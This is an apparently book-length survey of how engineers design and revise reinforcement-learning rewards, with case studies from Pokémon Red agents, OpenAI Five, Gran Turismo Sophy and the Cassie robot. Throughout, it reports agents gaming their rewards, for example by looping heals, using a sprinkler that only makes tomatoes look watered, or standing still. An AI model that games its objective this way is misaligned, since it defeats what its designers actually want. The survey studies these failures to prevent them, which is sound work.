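The training environment contains no lava, so every trajectory has zero steps on lava. The formula multiplies the true weight for lava by zero, whatever that weight is. The robot therefore learns something about grass and dirt from the written reward, but it remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

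The robot still has to act despite this uncertainty. Suppose the plausible weights for lava are −10, 0 and 10. Their average is 0, so a robot that maximises its expected return would take a short cut across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards. It then treats the weight as −10 and goes around the lava.

In simulations where lava covered 5% of the test maps, robots that used this method entered lava in fewer runs than robots that followed the written reward literally. This was also true when the robots had no lava detector and received only 50 sensor readings for each square. The task became much harder when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on the three familiar terrains, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

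The same caution makes the robot avoid new things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold and expect that robots will need to ask the designer about such cases. Their method may prevent a disaster that would have forced a revision, but someone still has to find out how good or bad the new terrain is.

Inverse reward design relies on designers to recognise bad behaviour only in the environments they have tested. Even this may be optimistic, since five of the 30 participants in Booth and colleagues' study submitted rewards that failed in the easy layout. The formula also treats mistakes as random deviations from a good choice, but most of the 30 shared the habit of rating states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such systematic errors to later work.

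### Choosing what the designer sees next

A robot can also use its uncertainty to decide which situation the designer should look at next. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes reward design as a loop in which the designer writes a reward that works in a few environments, eventually comes across one where it fails, adds that environment to the set and revises the reward. He and Dragan write that for many systems this process never ends. Their method tries to find the failures during development instead of waiting for the designer to come across them.

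The method maintains a set of plausible true rewards, using the designer model from inverse reward design. It scores each candidate environment M by how much a revision there would be expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty:

$$f(M) = H[w \mid D] - \mathbb{E}\big[H[w \mid D, \tilde w_M]\big]$$

w stands for the true reward's weights, D contains the rewards written so far and the environments they were written for, and w̃_M is the reward the designer would write after seeing M. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If all the plausible rewards lead to the same behaviour in some environment, a revision there would rule out none of them, and the score is close to zero. The method therefore looks for environments where they lead to different behaviour. In Hungry Thirsty, this would be a reason to show a participant opposite corners once a reward worked in adjacent ones.

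He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. They compared it with choosing environments at random and choosing the most crowded ones. With simulated designers, whose true reward the experimenters knew, the method produced better rewards than either alternative. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other vehicles where the current reward led the car to crash.

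They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds under each of the three ways of choosing environments. The car planned its path from a known model of the road, so these rounds involved no training. The experimenters counted violations of seven rules, including rules about collisions, leaving the road and stopping. Rewards designed with the method's environments led to the fewest violations on average in environments the experts had not seen. The experiment shows that four well-chosen environments are more useful than four others, but it doesn't show how many a designer needs, because the number of rounds was fixed.

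An automated search for environments where the car breaks one of the seven rules would have missed some of the failures the experts found most serious. In several of these, the car broke no rule but only narrowly avoided a collision, which the experts recognised as a problem when they watched it.

Designers who use this method don't have to imagine rare situations, but they must recognise a failure when they see one and write a reward that corrects it. They also need a simulator whose environments resemble those the car will encounter later. The method takes a lot of computation because it solves a planning problem for every plausible reward in every candidate environment. He and Dragan consider it intractable to use reinforcement learning instead of the planner without a more efficient approach.

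### Checking a reward before training

Watching a trained agent costs a training run for every revision. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, add that this way of judging rewards can also overfit them to the algorithm used. They propose comparing a reward directly with a person's judgement of example behaviour. The person says which of two trajectories is better, for a number of pairs. The designer calculates the return of each trajectory under the proposed reward and checks whether the returns put each pair in the same order. The result, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, is the same rank correlation that Booth and colleagues used:

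$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's judgement.

For example, the driving reward from the previous section ranks a driver who crashes on one trip in ten above a parked car, while a sensible person would reverse the two. Adding a successful drive and a crash to the comparison gives six pairs. The two rankings agree on five of them and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If the designer changes the crash penalty to −100, the risky driver averages −1 and the coefficient rises to 1. The designer has found and fixed the fault without training an agent. Potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient if episodes have no time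 limit and the trajectories share the same distribution of starting states.

Muslimani and colleagues first tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose between ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They chose a reward that trained a good agent 41% more often when they could see the coefficient than when they saw only the rewards. They also reported a lower mental workload with the coefficient, by a factor of 1.5.

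In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set the rewards themselves. They worked on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down on a marked pad. Its reward has eight weights, covering distance from the pad, speed, tilt, engine use and crashing, among other things. One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, of which the practitioners saw 15. After every change of weights, all the practitioners saw the new returns for both clips in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient. Nobody trained an agent during the session. Afterwards, the researchers trained agents on each practitioner's final reward and measured how often the agents landed on the pad.

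| Saw the coefficient | Final coefficient | Landings on the pad | Changes of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| No | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| No | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |
| No | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| No | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| Yes | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| Yes | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| Yes | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| Yes | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| Yes | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| Yes | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |

The average success rate was 63% with the coefficient and 20% without it, and practitioners who saw it reported about 30% less workload. The difference in success was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny, and all the successful landings in the group without the coefficient came from one practitioner. Another practitioner in that group made 79 changes and finished with weights that rewarded the lander for crashing.

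A high coefficient did not guarantee a useful reward. One practitioner reached 0.73 by rewarding only safe landings, but the agents landed on the pad just 17% of the time. This reward put most of the clips in the right order but gave an untrained agent little guidance. Another reward produced perfect landings with a coefficient of 0.62, while one with 0.68 produced none. The coefficient measures whether the reward orders known behaviour correctly, so a designer still has to train an agent to see whether it can learn from the reward.

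Practitioners changed their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it. No training took place between changes, so they don't count as rounds, but they suggest how many adjustments people will make when each one takes almost no effort.

The method needs someone who can reliably tell which of two clips is better, reward features that capture what this person cares about, and clips that show the relevant behaviour. If training later leads to an exploit unlike anything in the clips, the coefficient does not reflect it.

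Muslimani and colleagues then had a program choose the weights. The coefficient changes in jumps as pairs switch order, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation that a standard training procedure can maximise. In Lunar Lander, the resulting rewards led to successful landings 70% of the time, about as often as the rewards practitioners designed using the coefficient, compared with 100% for the task's standard reward. They proved that, in the limit where the approximation becomes exact, wrong answers do not change which reward is best, as long as the person is right more than half the time on every pair and some reward fits all the correct answers. This guarantee does not strictly apply to the smoother version they used in their experiments.

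### Repairing a reward from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who conjecture that manual revision can eventually succeed, automated more of the loop. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the engineer's written reward and learns a correction g for each transition:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and collects trajectories from it and from a reference policy, which might imitate a few human demonstrations. A person compares trajectories from the two policies, and the method uses all the comparisons so far to fit a new correction to the reward.

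Many corrections would fit the same answers, so the loss function, which training minimises, favours small and targeted ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{right}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{wrong}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big]$$

Here g(τ) is the discounted sum of the corrections along a trajectory. The first term pushes the repaired reward to agree with the person's answers. The second covers pairs that the written reward already ranked correctly, and discourages any change to them. The third covers pairs that it ranked wrongly, and discourages fixing them by raising the reward of the better trajectory, so the method tends to lower the reward of the worse one instead. The repair therefore works much like a penalty added by hand, except that the comparisons determine how large it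 is and where it applies. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as answers accumulate, so the method can still make other kinds of correction if the data require them.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this on four simulated tasks with known exploits. In a traffic task, the reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the self-driving cars blocked a slip road so that no one could join the motorway and slow the traffic. A policy for pandemic restrictions kept strict lockdowns in place when few people were infected, because the reward did not account for the political damage they caused. An insulin controller saved money in ways that harmed the patient's health. In a small grid, an agent that should have watered tomatoes went to a sprinkler that only made them look watered.

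After two corrections, or three rounds counting the original reward, the method performed much better than all the alternatives in three tasks and matched the best one in the traffic task. Its final policies also outperformed the reference policies in all four tasks. The results are averages over three training runs per task.

The tomato grid shows how an automated loop can get stuck. One alternative also learned a correction to the written reward, but it compared only trajectories from its own current policy, which passed a few tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler. Trajectories that touched more of these tomatoes won the comparisons, so the correction raised the reward around them. The next policy stayed in the same area and never found the tomatoes elsewhere. Another alternative, which learned a reward from scratch, still rewarded the agent after 1,800 comparisons for entering any square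 with a tomato, and the agent stayed at one. The reference policy kept the method from getting stuck in one area by supplying examples from outside the exploit. Even a randomly initialised reference policy was enough for the method to match or beat the alternatives.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that if two successive rounds produce the same policy, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy, so the loop can stop there. By then, the person has compared this policy's trajectories with the reference policy's. If the reference policy were better, the repaired reward would have ranked it higher, and training would not have produced the same policy again. The proof assumes that the person answers without error about every pair, that the repaired reward fits all the answers, and that training finds the best policy. It does not show that the policy will ever stop changing.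 It avoids the impossibility result of Skalse and colleagues, which applies to the set of all policies, because it rules out reward hacking only between the repeated policy and the reference policy.

A repaired reward can still fail with more training. Longer training on the repaired reward gave equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but the insulin controller's performance eventually declined.

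In these experiments, the researchers simulated people's answers from the true reward, with some random errors, because asking experts would have cost too much. Each round used 361 comparisons in the grid and traffic tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. To compare two insulin records, a doctor would have to judge sequences of up to 1,920 steps. In the tomato grid, a person who went by appearances could prefer the sprinkler and teach the agent to keep using it. The simulated answers didn't have this problem because they came from a reward that counted only tomatoes the agent had actually watered.

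## Game-playing agents

An engineer who trains an agent on a video game can read exactly where the player is and what has happened from the game's memory. Much can still go wrong, for example in Pokémon Red, a role-playing game released for the Game Boy in 1996. The player explores a large world, catches creatures called Pokémon, and raises their levels by winning battles against wild Pokémon and rival trainers. To finish the game, the player has to beat eight gym leaders and then a champion. Buildings called Pokémon Centers restore the party's health. If every Pokémon in the party faints (a blackout), the player restarts at the last Center visited, or at home in Pallet Town if there was none.

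The game has no score, so engineers have to write the whole reward. Several teams have done so since 2023, and some people worked on more than one project.

### Pixels, levels and coordinates

The programmer Peter Whidden popularized the idea with a video, *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym* describes the changes he made. The agent pressed the buttons of an emulated Game Boy in sessions that covered two hours of game time and took about six minutes to run. Forty sessions ran at once.

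Whidden first rewarded the agent for seeing new screens, defined as those whose pixels differed noticeably from earlier ones. Animated water also changes the pixels, so the agent sometimes stood still and watched it. Even so, the reward got the agent out of Pallet Town and through Viridian Forest towards the first gym. But the agent got no reward for fighting, and it ran away from every battle.

Whidden then added a reward based on the total level of the Pokémon in the party. The agent began to fight and catch Pokémon. It later used the computer in a Pokémon Center to store some of them. Storing a Pokémon does no harm in the game, since the player can take it out again, but it lowered the party's total level, so the agent lost a large amount of reward at once. From then on, the agent avoided Pokémon Centers and stopped healing its party there.

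Whidden changed the reward again, and the agent went back to healing. GamesRadar does not specify the change, though the video's chapter list puts a chapter on healing right after the one on the computer. A common remedy for this kind of problem is to reward only a new highest total, so that the agent loses no reward by storing a Pokémon and gains none by taking it out again.

The agent eventually beat Brock, the first gym leader, partly by luck. Brock's rock Pokémon are weak against water attacks, but the agent had not learned this from any revision of the reward. It used a water attack in one session because its Squirtle had run out of every other move.

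As another side effect of the level reward, the agent bought a Magikarp, a weak Pokémon, more than 10,000 times. A salesman near Mt. Moon, the cave after the first gym, sells it at a high price, and buying it immediately adds five levels to the party's total. He sells only one per game, so each purchase came from a separate playthrough. If every session lasted two hours, Whidden's 50,000 hours of play would amount to about 25,000 sessions.

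The agent also found a fixed sequence of steps that guaranteed it would catch the first wild Pokémon with a single throw. The game's random numbers depend on the player's inputs, so the same inputs always produce the same outcome. Changing the reward would not have removed this trick, because Whidden wanted the agent to catch Pokémon. An engineer could instead add random button presses at the start of each episode.

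The agent never found its way through Mt. Moon, where a reward for unfamiliar screens gives little guidance because the passages look much alike. Whidden later published a second version of the code in *Train RL agents to play Pokemon Red*, under the name PWhiddy. It rewards new map coordinates instead of new screens. This addresses two faults, since moving water does not change the player's coordinates and two identical-looking passages have different ones. With the second version, the agent reaches Cerulean City, on the far side of Mt. Moon. Whidden made other changes too, so the new reward may not be the only reason. The project went through at least four rounds: a reward for new screens, an added reward for levels, a change so that the reward no longer kept the agent out of Pokémon Centers, and a reward for new coordinates.

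Other hobbyists left less detailed records. In *pokemonRed*, aboundy (2023) kept a change log over ten days, with entries such as "tested money reward", "money by 0.1" and "death set to -0.05". The entries evidently record adjustments to reward weights, but they do not show which behaviour prompted each change, and most of them cannot be matched to a training run.

### Four rewards tested separately

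Whidden later worked with five other people on a more systematic study, *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), which gives the full reward and reports the effects of removing or enlarging its parts. The team set the agent seven milestones in roughly the first fifth of the game, up to the end of the story in Cerulean City, and trained each version five times with PPO. The paper presents the finished reward and does not say how many versions came before it. Its experiments compare variants of one design, so they do not count as successive rounds.

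The reward is the sum of four parts:

$$R = R_{\text{event}} + R_{\text{nav}} + R_{\text{heal}} + R_{\text{lvl}}$$

The agent receives 2 for each completed event, such as beating a trainer or advancing the story, and 0.005 for each map coordinate it visits for the first time in an episode. One event is therefore worth as much as 400 new coordinates. The healing reward depends on how much health each of up to six Pokémon regains. If h₁ is the first Pokémon's health as a fraction of its maximum, h₁′ is the same fraction a step later, and so on for the others, the reward is

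$$R_{\text{heal}} = 2.5\,\big[(h_1' - h_1) + (h_2' - h_2) + \dots + (h_6' - h_6)\big]$$

The agent receives the healing reward only when health rises, whether from a Pokémon Center, a potion or a level gain. Restoring one Pokémon from zero to full health earns 2.5, more than the reward for an event.

The level reward depends on the sum of the party's levels, L:

$$R_{\text{lvl}} = 0.5\,\min\left(L,\; \frac{L - 22}{4} + 22\right)$$

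Once the party's levels total more than 22, which Pleines and colleagues consider reasonable for the second gym, each further level counts for only a quarter as much. This weakens the incentive to collect levels for their own sake. Five extra levels add 2.5 to the reward if the total stays below 22, but only about 0.6 if it is already above, so a Magikarp adds less reward by the time the agent reaches Mt. Moon.

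The table gives average results. Cerulean City lies beyond Mt. Moon, and Misty is the leader of its gym.

| Starting Pokémon | Reward | Times healed | Center visits | Blackouts | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle | All four parts | 12.8 | 19.1 | 9.1 | 85% | 27% |
| Squirtle | No healing reward | 1.5 | 0.04 | 9.7 | 91% | 7% |
| Squirtle | No level reward | 11.7 | 20.3 | 9.0 | 79% | 31% |
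| Squirtle | No navigation reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Squirtle | Navigation reward × 10 | 0.02 | 0 | 3.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Charmander | All four parts | 25.9 | 57.8 | 6.0 | 53% | 2% |
| Charmander | No healing reward | 2.7 | 0.01 | 8.5 | 88% | 0% |
| Bulbasaur | All four parts | 399.3 | 88.2 | 7.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Bulbasaur | No healing reward | 8.7 | 0.01 | 10.0 | 26% | 0% |

### Healing without end

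With Bulbasaur, the agent healed about 399 times per run, compared with 13 for the baseline with Squirtle. It had found a way to prolong battles with the wild Zubats in Mt. Moon almost indefinitely. Bulbasaur's Leech Seed drains health from the opponent and gives it to Bulbasaur, and Zubat's Leech Life works similarly, so each side kept draining the other and recovering. The agent earned reward every time Bulbasaur recovered health. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent walked to a Pokémon Center for one more healing reward, then returned to the cave. It beat Brock in 95% of episodes but never reached Cerulean City.

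The exploit did not depend on Leech Seed. In some runs with Charmander, some with a recurrent network that gave the agent memory, and some in which the agent chose its own starting Pokémon, the agent settled on fighting wild Pokémon near Pallet Town and going home to be healed by the player's mother. Those runs never got above 80% against Brock.

The healing reward has the same fault as the one that led the bicycle agent to ride in circles. The agent gets a reward when its health rises but no penalty when its health falls, so it can collect the reward repeatedly by losing health and then healing. A potential-based version would subtract the same amount for lost health, so the battles with Zubats would earn roughly nothing. Pleines and colleagues only tried removing the healing reward.

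Removing the healing reward also hurt performance. With Squirtle, visits to Pokémon Centers fell from 19 per episode to almost none, while the number of blackouts barely changed. Visiting a Center restores health and sets where the player restarts after a blackout. An agent that has never entered one restarts in Pallet Town and has to retrace a path that earns no navigation reward, since the coordinates along it are no longer new. The agent still reached Cerulean City slightly more often than before, but it took about 28,800 steps instead of 25,300, and it beat Misty in only 7% of episodes instead of 27%.

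The agent had little chance of discovering this benefit of Centers by itself. Pleines and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.997, so the agent in effect looked ahead about 333 steps, but a blackout may come thousands of steps after the visit that would have reduced the setback. The healing reward gave the agent an immediate reason to visit, unrelated to the restart point.

The reward's net effect depended on the starting Pokémon. Without the reward, agents with Charmander reached Cerulean City in 88% of episodes instead of 53%, and agents with Bulbasaur in 26% instead of none. Agents with Squirtle seldom used the exploit, so they had less to gain from removing the reward. Results varied widely between runs. For example, the baseline averaged 19 Center visits, with a standard deviation of almost 20.

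### Too much exploration, and a reward that outlived its purpose

Without the navigation reward, the agent visited about 35 coordinates and achieved none of the milestones. With the reward set ten times higher, it beat Brock in only 4% of episodes. It did almost nothing but explore, avoiding battles and menus, which take up steps. This is a common risk with exploration rewards. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) describe agents that pursue such rewards instead of playing the game properly, and argue that researchers know little about how much these rewards change behaviour.

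The agent with the enlarged reward explored less than the baseline, visiting 3,284 coordinates per episode compared with 4,275. Episodes start at 10,240 steps and grow by 2,048 for every completed event, so an agent that fights trainers gets more time to explore. The published averages suggest that the baseline's episodes lasted about 89,000 steps and the other agent's about 16,000. This assumes that about 13 events were already complete at the start, since even the agent that barely left home recorded about that many. At 0.05 per coordinate, the baseline's route would have earned about 214 in navigation reward, compared with 164 for the agent with the enlarged reward.

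The baseline, however, explored more slowly, at about 0.05 new coordinates per step compared with 0.2. An agent that looks only 333 steps ahead does better by walking quickly now than by winning a battle that extends the episode later. Both the discount factor and the weight therefore contributed to the poor result, and an engineer who looked only at the weight might have blamed the wrong setting.

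The same short horizon affected the choice of a starting Pokémon. When agents could choose, they consistently took Charmander, although Squirtle is far better against Brock. Charmander was one step closer than Squirtle and two steps closer than Bulbasaur. Delaying the event reward of 2 by one step reduces its value by 0.006. Beating Brock takes over 3,000 steps, so the event reward of 2 for beating him is worth only about 0.0002 at that distance.

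Removing the level reward did no such damage. The agent completed 4.6 of the seven milestones on average, compared with 4.2 for the baseline, and its strongest Pokémon reached the same level. Whidden had added a level reward because the agent ran away from battles. By the time of this study, the agent also received reward for events, most of which are battles against trainers, so it had a reason to fight even without the level reward.

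The event reward also had a weakness, in that it gave 2 for both an optional potion and a gym badge, and agents often skipped Misty. No version reached the third gym, because a tree blocks the way. To remove it, the agent has to obtain the item HM01, use it to teach a suitable Pokémon the move Cut, and then use the move through a menu. Nothing earlier in the game requires these steps. Pleines and colleagues think the agent would need another reward for them, and warn that refining the reward further may create more opportunities for exploits. Each attempt would also be slow, since one training run took about 36 hours and the evaluation took about another 36.

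### Finishing the game with extra help

Pleines's co-author David Rubinstein and several colleagues announced in *Beating Pokemon Red with RL and <10M Parameters* (2025) that their agent could complete the game. They rewarded many more things than the four-part design did, and they made the task somewhat easier.

The agents played whole games, but the program periodically cleared its record of the places, people and objects that an agent had already visited. *The Environment*, part of the project's documentation, calls the periods between these resets "mini-episodes". Each reset made the exploration rewards available again, so an agent deep into a long game could still earn them nearby. Rewards that an agent could collect only once per mini-episode also became available again.

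The team then noticed several exploits on maps of where the agents spent their time. According to *Metrics and Visualization*, agents avoided battles because fighting took time they could have spent collecting exploration reward. They earned the reward for finding hidden objects mostly by gambling. When the team gave the wrong weight to cutting trees, the agents settled on a circular route that included as many trees as possible in each mini-episode. The same account mentions a healing reward that the team "finally" tuned correctly, which suggests several attempts, but it gives no weights or dates for them.

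A reward for exploring everywhere did not get the agents to the places that mattered most. They had to spend a long time in the Rocket Hideout, a base under a casino, to advance the story. In the discussion that followed the announcement, someone who was apparently one of the developers said that before important areas earned extra reward, the agents wandered the world collecting other rewards or stayed in Lavender Tower fighting wild Gastly. The team therefore added rewards for particular maps. *Results* calls these the team's least favourite addition because they tell the agent where to go. A human player learns this from the game's dialogue, but the agent could not read it, and the developers saw no way to do without the rewards.

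Some fixes gave the agent more information instead of changing the reward. Without a record of where it had been, the agent tended to revisit the same areas, so the developers added an image of the screen that marked unvisited places. *Observations* also lists the number of steps left in the Safari Zone, an area with a step limit, which the team added to stop the agent from walking there aimlessly. Another input told the agent where it would restart after a blackout. This might help it learn the use of Pokémon Centers, which the agents in the earlier study had not learned, but the developers were not sure the input was necessary.

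The developers also wrote scripts that acted for the agent. These supplied unlimited money, threw away unimportant items when the bag was full, solved the boulder puzzles, taught and used the move Surf, and blocked an exit near the end of the game. During development, the team also used scripts that taught and used Cut, raised the Pokémon to their maximum strength, operated the lifts and switched off wild battles, but later removed them.

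The agent won with each of the remaining scripts switched off one at a time, but at the time of writing the developers had no stable run with all of them off. The project shows that a team can get an agent to the end of a very long game by both revising the reward and simplifying the task. It gives much weaker evidence that revising the reward alone would have been enough. The best evidence for this is the move Cut, which had stopped every agent in the earlier study. The team first scripted it and later had the agent learn it.

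### Penalties for going in circles

*PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) was a smaller project that focused on repetitive behaviour. It split the opening of the game into three tasks: leaving the house, reaching tall grass, and winning the first battle against a rival. Mudireddy and Patibandla contrast their work with the study by Pleines and colleagues, which they say used a reward with more than 25 parts, although Pleines and colleagues list only four.

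In early experiments, agents paced between two tiles to collect a small reward for movement, pressed the A button repeatedly, or opened menus for no reason. One learned to save the game after coming downstairs. The researchers added penalties large enough to outweigh everything else in the reward, and training collapsed. They cut the penalties to about a tenth, and training worked again. They also removed the Start and Select buttons from the agent's controls, which made the menu exploit impossible.

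The final system penalises loops in three ways. It applies a small penalty when the agent has visited a tile more than three times and a larger one after more than five visits. It also penalises repeated patterns in the last 20 button presses and repeated returns to the same small area. Most individual penalties lie between 0.02 and 0.2. The agent also receives 0.2 for each tile it moves, so pacing back and forth may still increase the total reward until several penalties apply together.

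Mudireddy and Patibandla report that loops occurred in 41.2% of 1,000 episodes without the system and in 4.7% of 1,000 with it. They counted an episode as a loop if the agent visited one tile more than ten times or if the pattern detector fired more than 20 times. The penalties target these same two quantities, so the drop mainly shows that the agent learned to avoid the penalties. An agent that walked a wider circuit could waste just as much time without being counted as looping. Comparing success rates on the three tasks with and without the system would have been better, but they report none without it. With it, agents left the house in about 65% of episodes, reached the grass in about 60% and won around half of their battles.

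The figures on button presses are also hard to interpret. The share of movement actions rose from 27.2% to 68.2% after the researchers penalized repeated presses and removed the two buttons. The reported entropy, which measures how evenly the agent uses its buttons, rose from 1.21 to 1.82 bits. But the shares they give for the earlier agent imply an entropy of at least 1.9 bits, so those shares and the reported entropy cannot describe the same distribution.

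The agent could also see which tiles it had visited, as in Rubinstein's project. In a separate comparison over 300,000 steps, this information raised the number of different positions per episode from 34 to 48.

### Two large projects

OpenAI Five, a far larger project, needed little revision of its reward. OpenAI trained it to play Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, and it beat the reigning world champions in 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that team members who knew the game wrote the reward at the start of the project and made only minor adjustments when new versions came out.

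The reward covers winning, gold, experience, health, deaths and the destruction of buildings. Killing an enemy hero has its own weight of −0.6, because the gold and experience from a kill already earn a lot and the negative weight keeps the total from being too large.

The system learned by playing against itself, which created a particular risk. If both teams gain reward from collecting gold, they might both do well by leaving each other alone. The designers therefore subtracted the enemy team's average reward from that of each hero:

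$$\rho_i' = \rho_i - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j \in \text{enemies}} \rho_j$$

If every hero on both sides collects a reward of 10 without fighting, each ends up with 0. A team can now gain only by doing better than its opponent, so a truce cannot benefit both sides. The designers made this change before any such exploit could become established.

Other parts of the reward changed on a schedule. A setting called team spirit, τ, determined how much of a hero's reward came from the average of its team:

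$$r_i = (1 - \tau)\,\rho_i' + \tau\,\bar{\rho}'$$

At τ = 0 each hero receives only what it earns, which makes it easier to learn basic skills. At τ = 1 all five receive the same amount, so a hero has no reason to take gold that a teammate could use better. The designers raised τ during training. They also scaled down every reward except the one for winning, multiplying the others by 0.6 for every ten minutes played. Heroes become much stronger and earn more rewards as a game goes on, so without this correction training would have concentrated on the late game. Neither change was a response to an exploit, so neither counts as a round of redesign.

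Sony trained Gran Turismo Sophy to drive in a realistic racing game, where it had to avoid causing collisions. No precise rule defines who is at fault in a collision, so racing stewards decide by judgement. *Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes a hand-tuned weighted sum that rewards progress and overtaking and penalises leaving the track, hitting walls and sliding. It also includes three collision penalties, for any contact, for running into the car ahead and for unsporting contact. The penalty for any contact is easy to compute, but it also punishes a driver whom someone else has hit. If it is too high, the agent has reason to give way whenever another car comes near.

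The paper reports two competitions between the agent's team and some of the best human players. In July 2021 the human team won by 86 points to 70. The developers then enlarged the neural network, changed the training procedure and practice opponents, and slightly changed some of the rewards. In October the agent's team won by 104 to 52. The rewards therefore went through at least two rounds of design. Because the developers changed so much at once, the result does not show how much the revised rewards contributed. Later researchers tried to automate reward design for the same game.

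## Robots and simulated bodies

A simulated robot can complete its task while moving in a way that would damage a real one. Its designers may notice only when they run the policy on hardware, and each test takes time and risks damaging the robot. The simulator also never matches the robot exactly, so a policy can fail on the robot even if the reward is sound.

### Cassie learns to stand still

Cassie is a two-legged robot about one metre tall that weighs 31 kg, most of it in the pelvis. In *Iterative Reinforcement Learning Based Design of Dynamic Locomotion Skills for Cassie* (2019), Xie, Clary and colleagues trained Cassie's policies in simulation, tested them on the physical robot, and revised the reward several times.

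The first reward was for following a reference motion recorded from an older, hand-tuned controller. The robot learned to step in place, but its pelvis shook, both in simulation and on the hardware. The simulated robot could still do its task, so a task metric such as time without falling would not have reflected the problem. On the real robot, the shaking causes excessive wear.

The researchers then wrote a reward for a steadier pelvis:

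$$r = 0.5\,e^{-\lVert\omega\rVert^2} + 0.5\,r_{\text{speed}}$$

Here ω is the angular velocity of the pelvis, and r_speed rewards the robot for keeping to the commanded speed, which was zero because the robot was supposed to step on the spot. They first continued training the existing policy on the new reward (fine-tuning), but the robot learned to stand still instead of stepping.

Under this formula, a motionless robot earns the maximum of 1 at every time step (if r_speed also peaks at 1), because its pelvis is steady and its speed is exactly right. A robot that steps perfectly on the spot while its pelvis turns at 0.5 radians per second earns about 0.89. The old reward encouraged stepping through the reference motion, but the new one had no term for it. Xie and colleagues remark that standing still is a perfectly usable policy for this reward, but it counts as an exploit because they did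 not want it. A simulated humanoid in *PhySA* (2026) similarly learned to sit, after a vision-language model had given it near-zero scores while it was still falling.

### Keeping the previous gait

The obvious patch would have been another reward term, for stepping. Xie and colleagues object that adapting a policy through repeated small additions makes the reward ever more cumbersome and can change the behaviour in unexpected ways. They kept the new reward as it was and penalised the policy for departing from its predecessor:

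$$J_{\text{total}} = J_{\text{rl}} - w\,J_{\text{sp}}$$

J_rl is the expected return under the new reward. J_sp measures how far the new policy's actions differ from the old policy's, and the weight w sets how much that difference matters. If w is zero, the robot can go back to standing still, and if w is very large, the new policy copies the old one, including the shaking.

To calculate J_sp, the researchers stored a set D of states, each paired with the action the old policy would take there:

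$$J_{\text{sp}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\big[(m_{\text{new}}(s) - m_{\text{old}}(s))^2\big]$$

The functions m_new and m_old give each policy's action before any random noise. The researchers collected the states with noise, however, because a steady gait passes through nearly the same positions at every step, so a recording of undisturbed walking contains no examples of recovery from a stumble. They ran the old policy with random noise of about 0.1 radians on its actions, which pushed the robot off its usual gait. In each state it reached, they recorded the action the policy would have chosen without noise. The samples therefore include examples of returning to the gait as well as staying in it.

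Adding noise while collecting samples helped small networks learn to copy a stepping policy. The original policy scored about 395 over 400 control steps. Networks trained on 600 of the noisy samples scored 394, while networks trained on samples collected without noise scored 66.

To steady the robot's pelvis, each training iteration used 3,000 samples from a fixed stored set and 3,000 new steps of experience. The new policy started from scratch, so it learned about the old gait only from the stored samples. With the new policy, the robot's pelvis moved much more smoothly while the robot stepped in place, both in simulation and on the hardware.

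This probably worked because simulated episodes began mid-step, in positions taken from the reference motion. A policy that matched the old one in those positions would keep stepping, while one that stood still would have to differ from it in many of the stored states.

### Softer steps and higher feet

Xie and colleagues extended the method to a policy that could make the robot walk at different speeds, and the robot's pelvis shook in the same way. They later combined several policies into one that covered speeds from 0.4 metres per second backwards to 1.2 metres per second forwards. On a treadmill, the physical robot reached 1.14 metres per second.

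The joints still moved noisily, so the researchers trained another policy with a reward only for low joint acceleration, again holding it close to its predecessor. That reward would be useless by itself, because a robot that never moves has no joint acceleration. The stored samples preserved the walking, so the reward only had to specify the desired change. With the new policy, the physical robot put its feet down more softly and quietly.

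The researchers also revised the reward to make the robot step higher. Earlier policies lifted the feet by up to 10 cm, so they penalised any lift of less than 20 cm. The new policy lifted the feet up to 20 cm and still walked well. When the researchers placed boards in front of the physical robot, it stumbled but recovered after several steps, although it had never met such obstacles in training.

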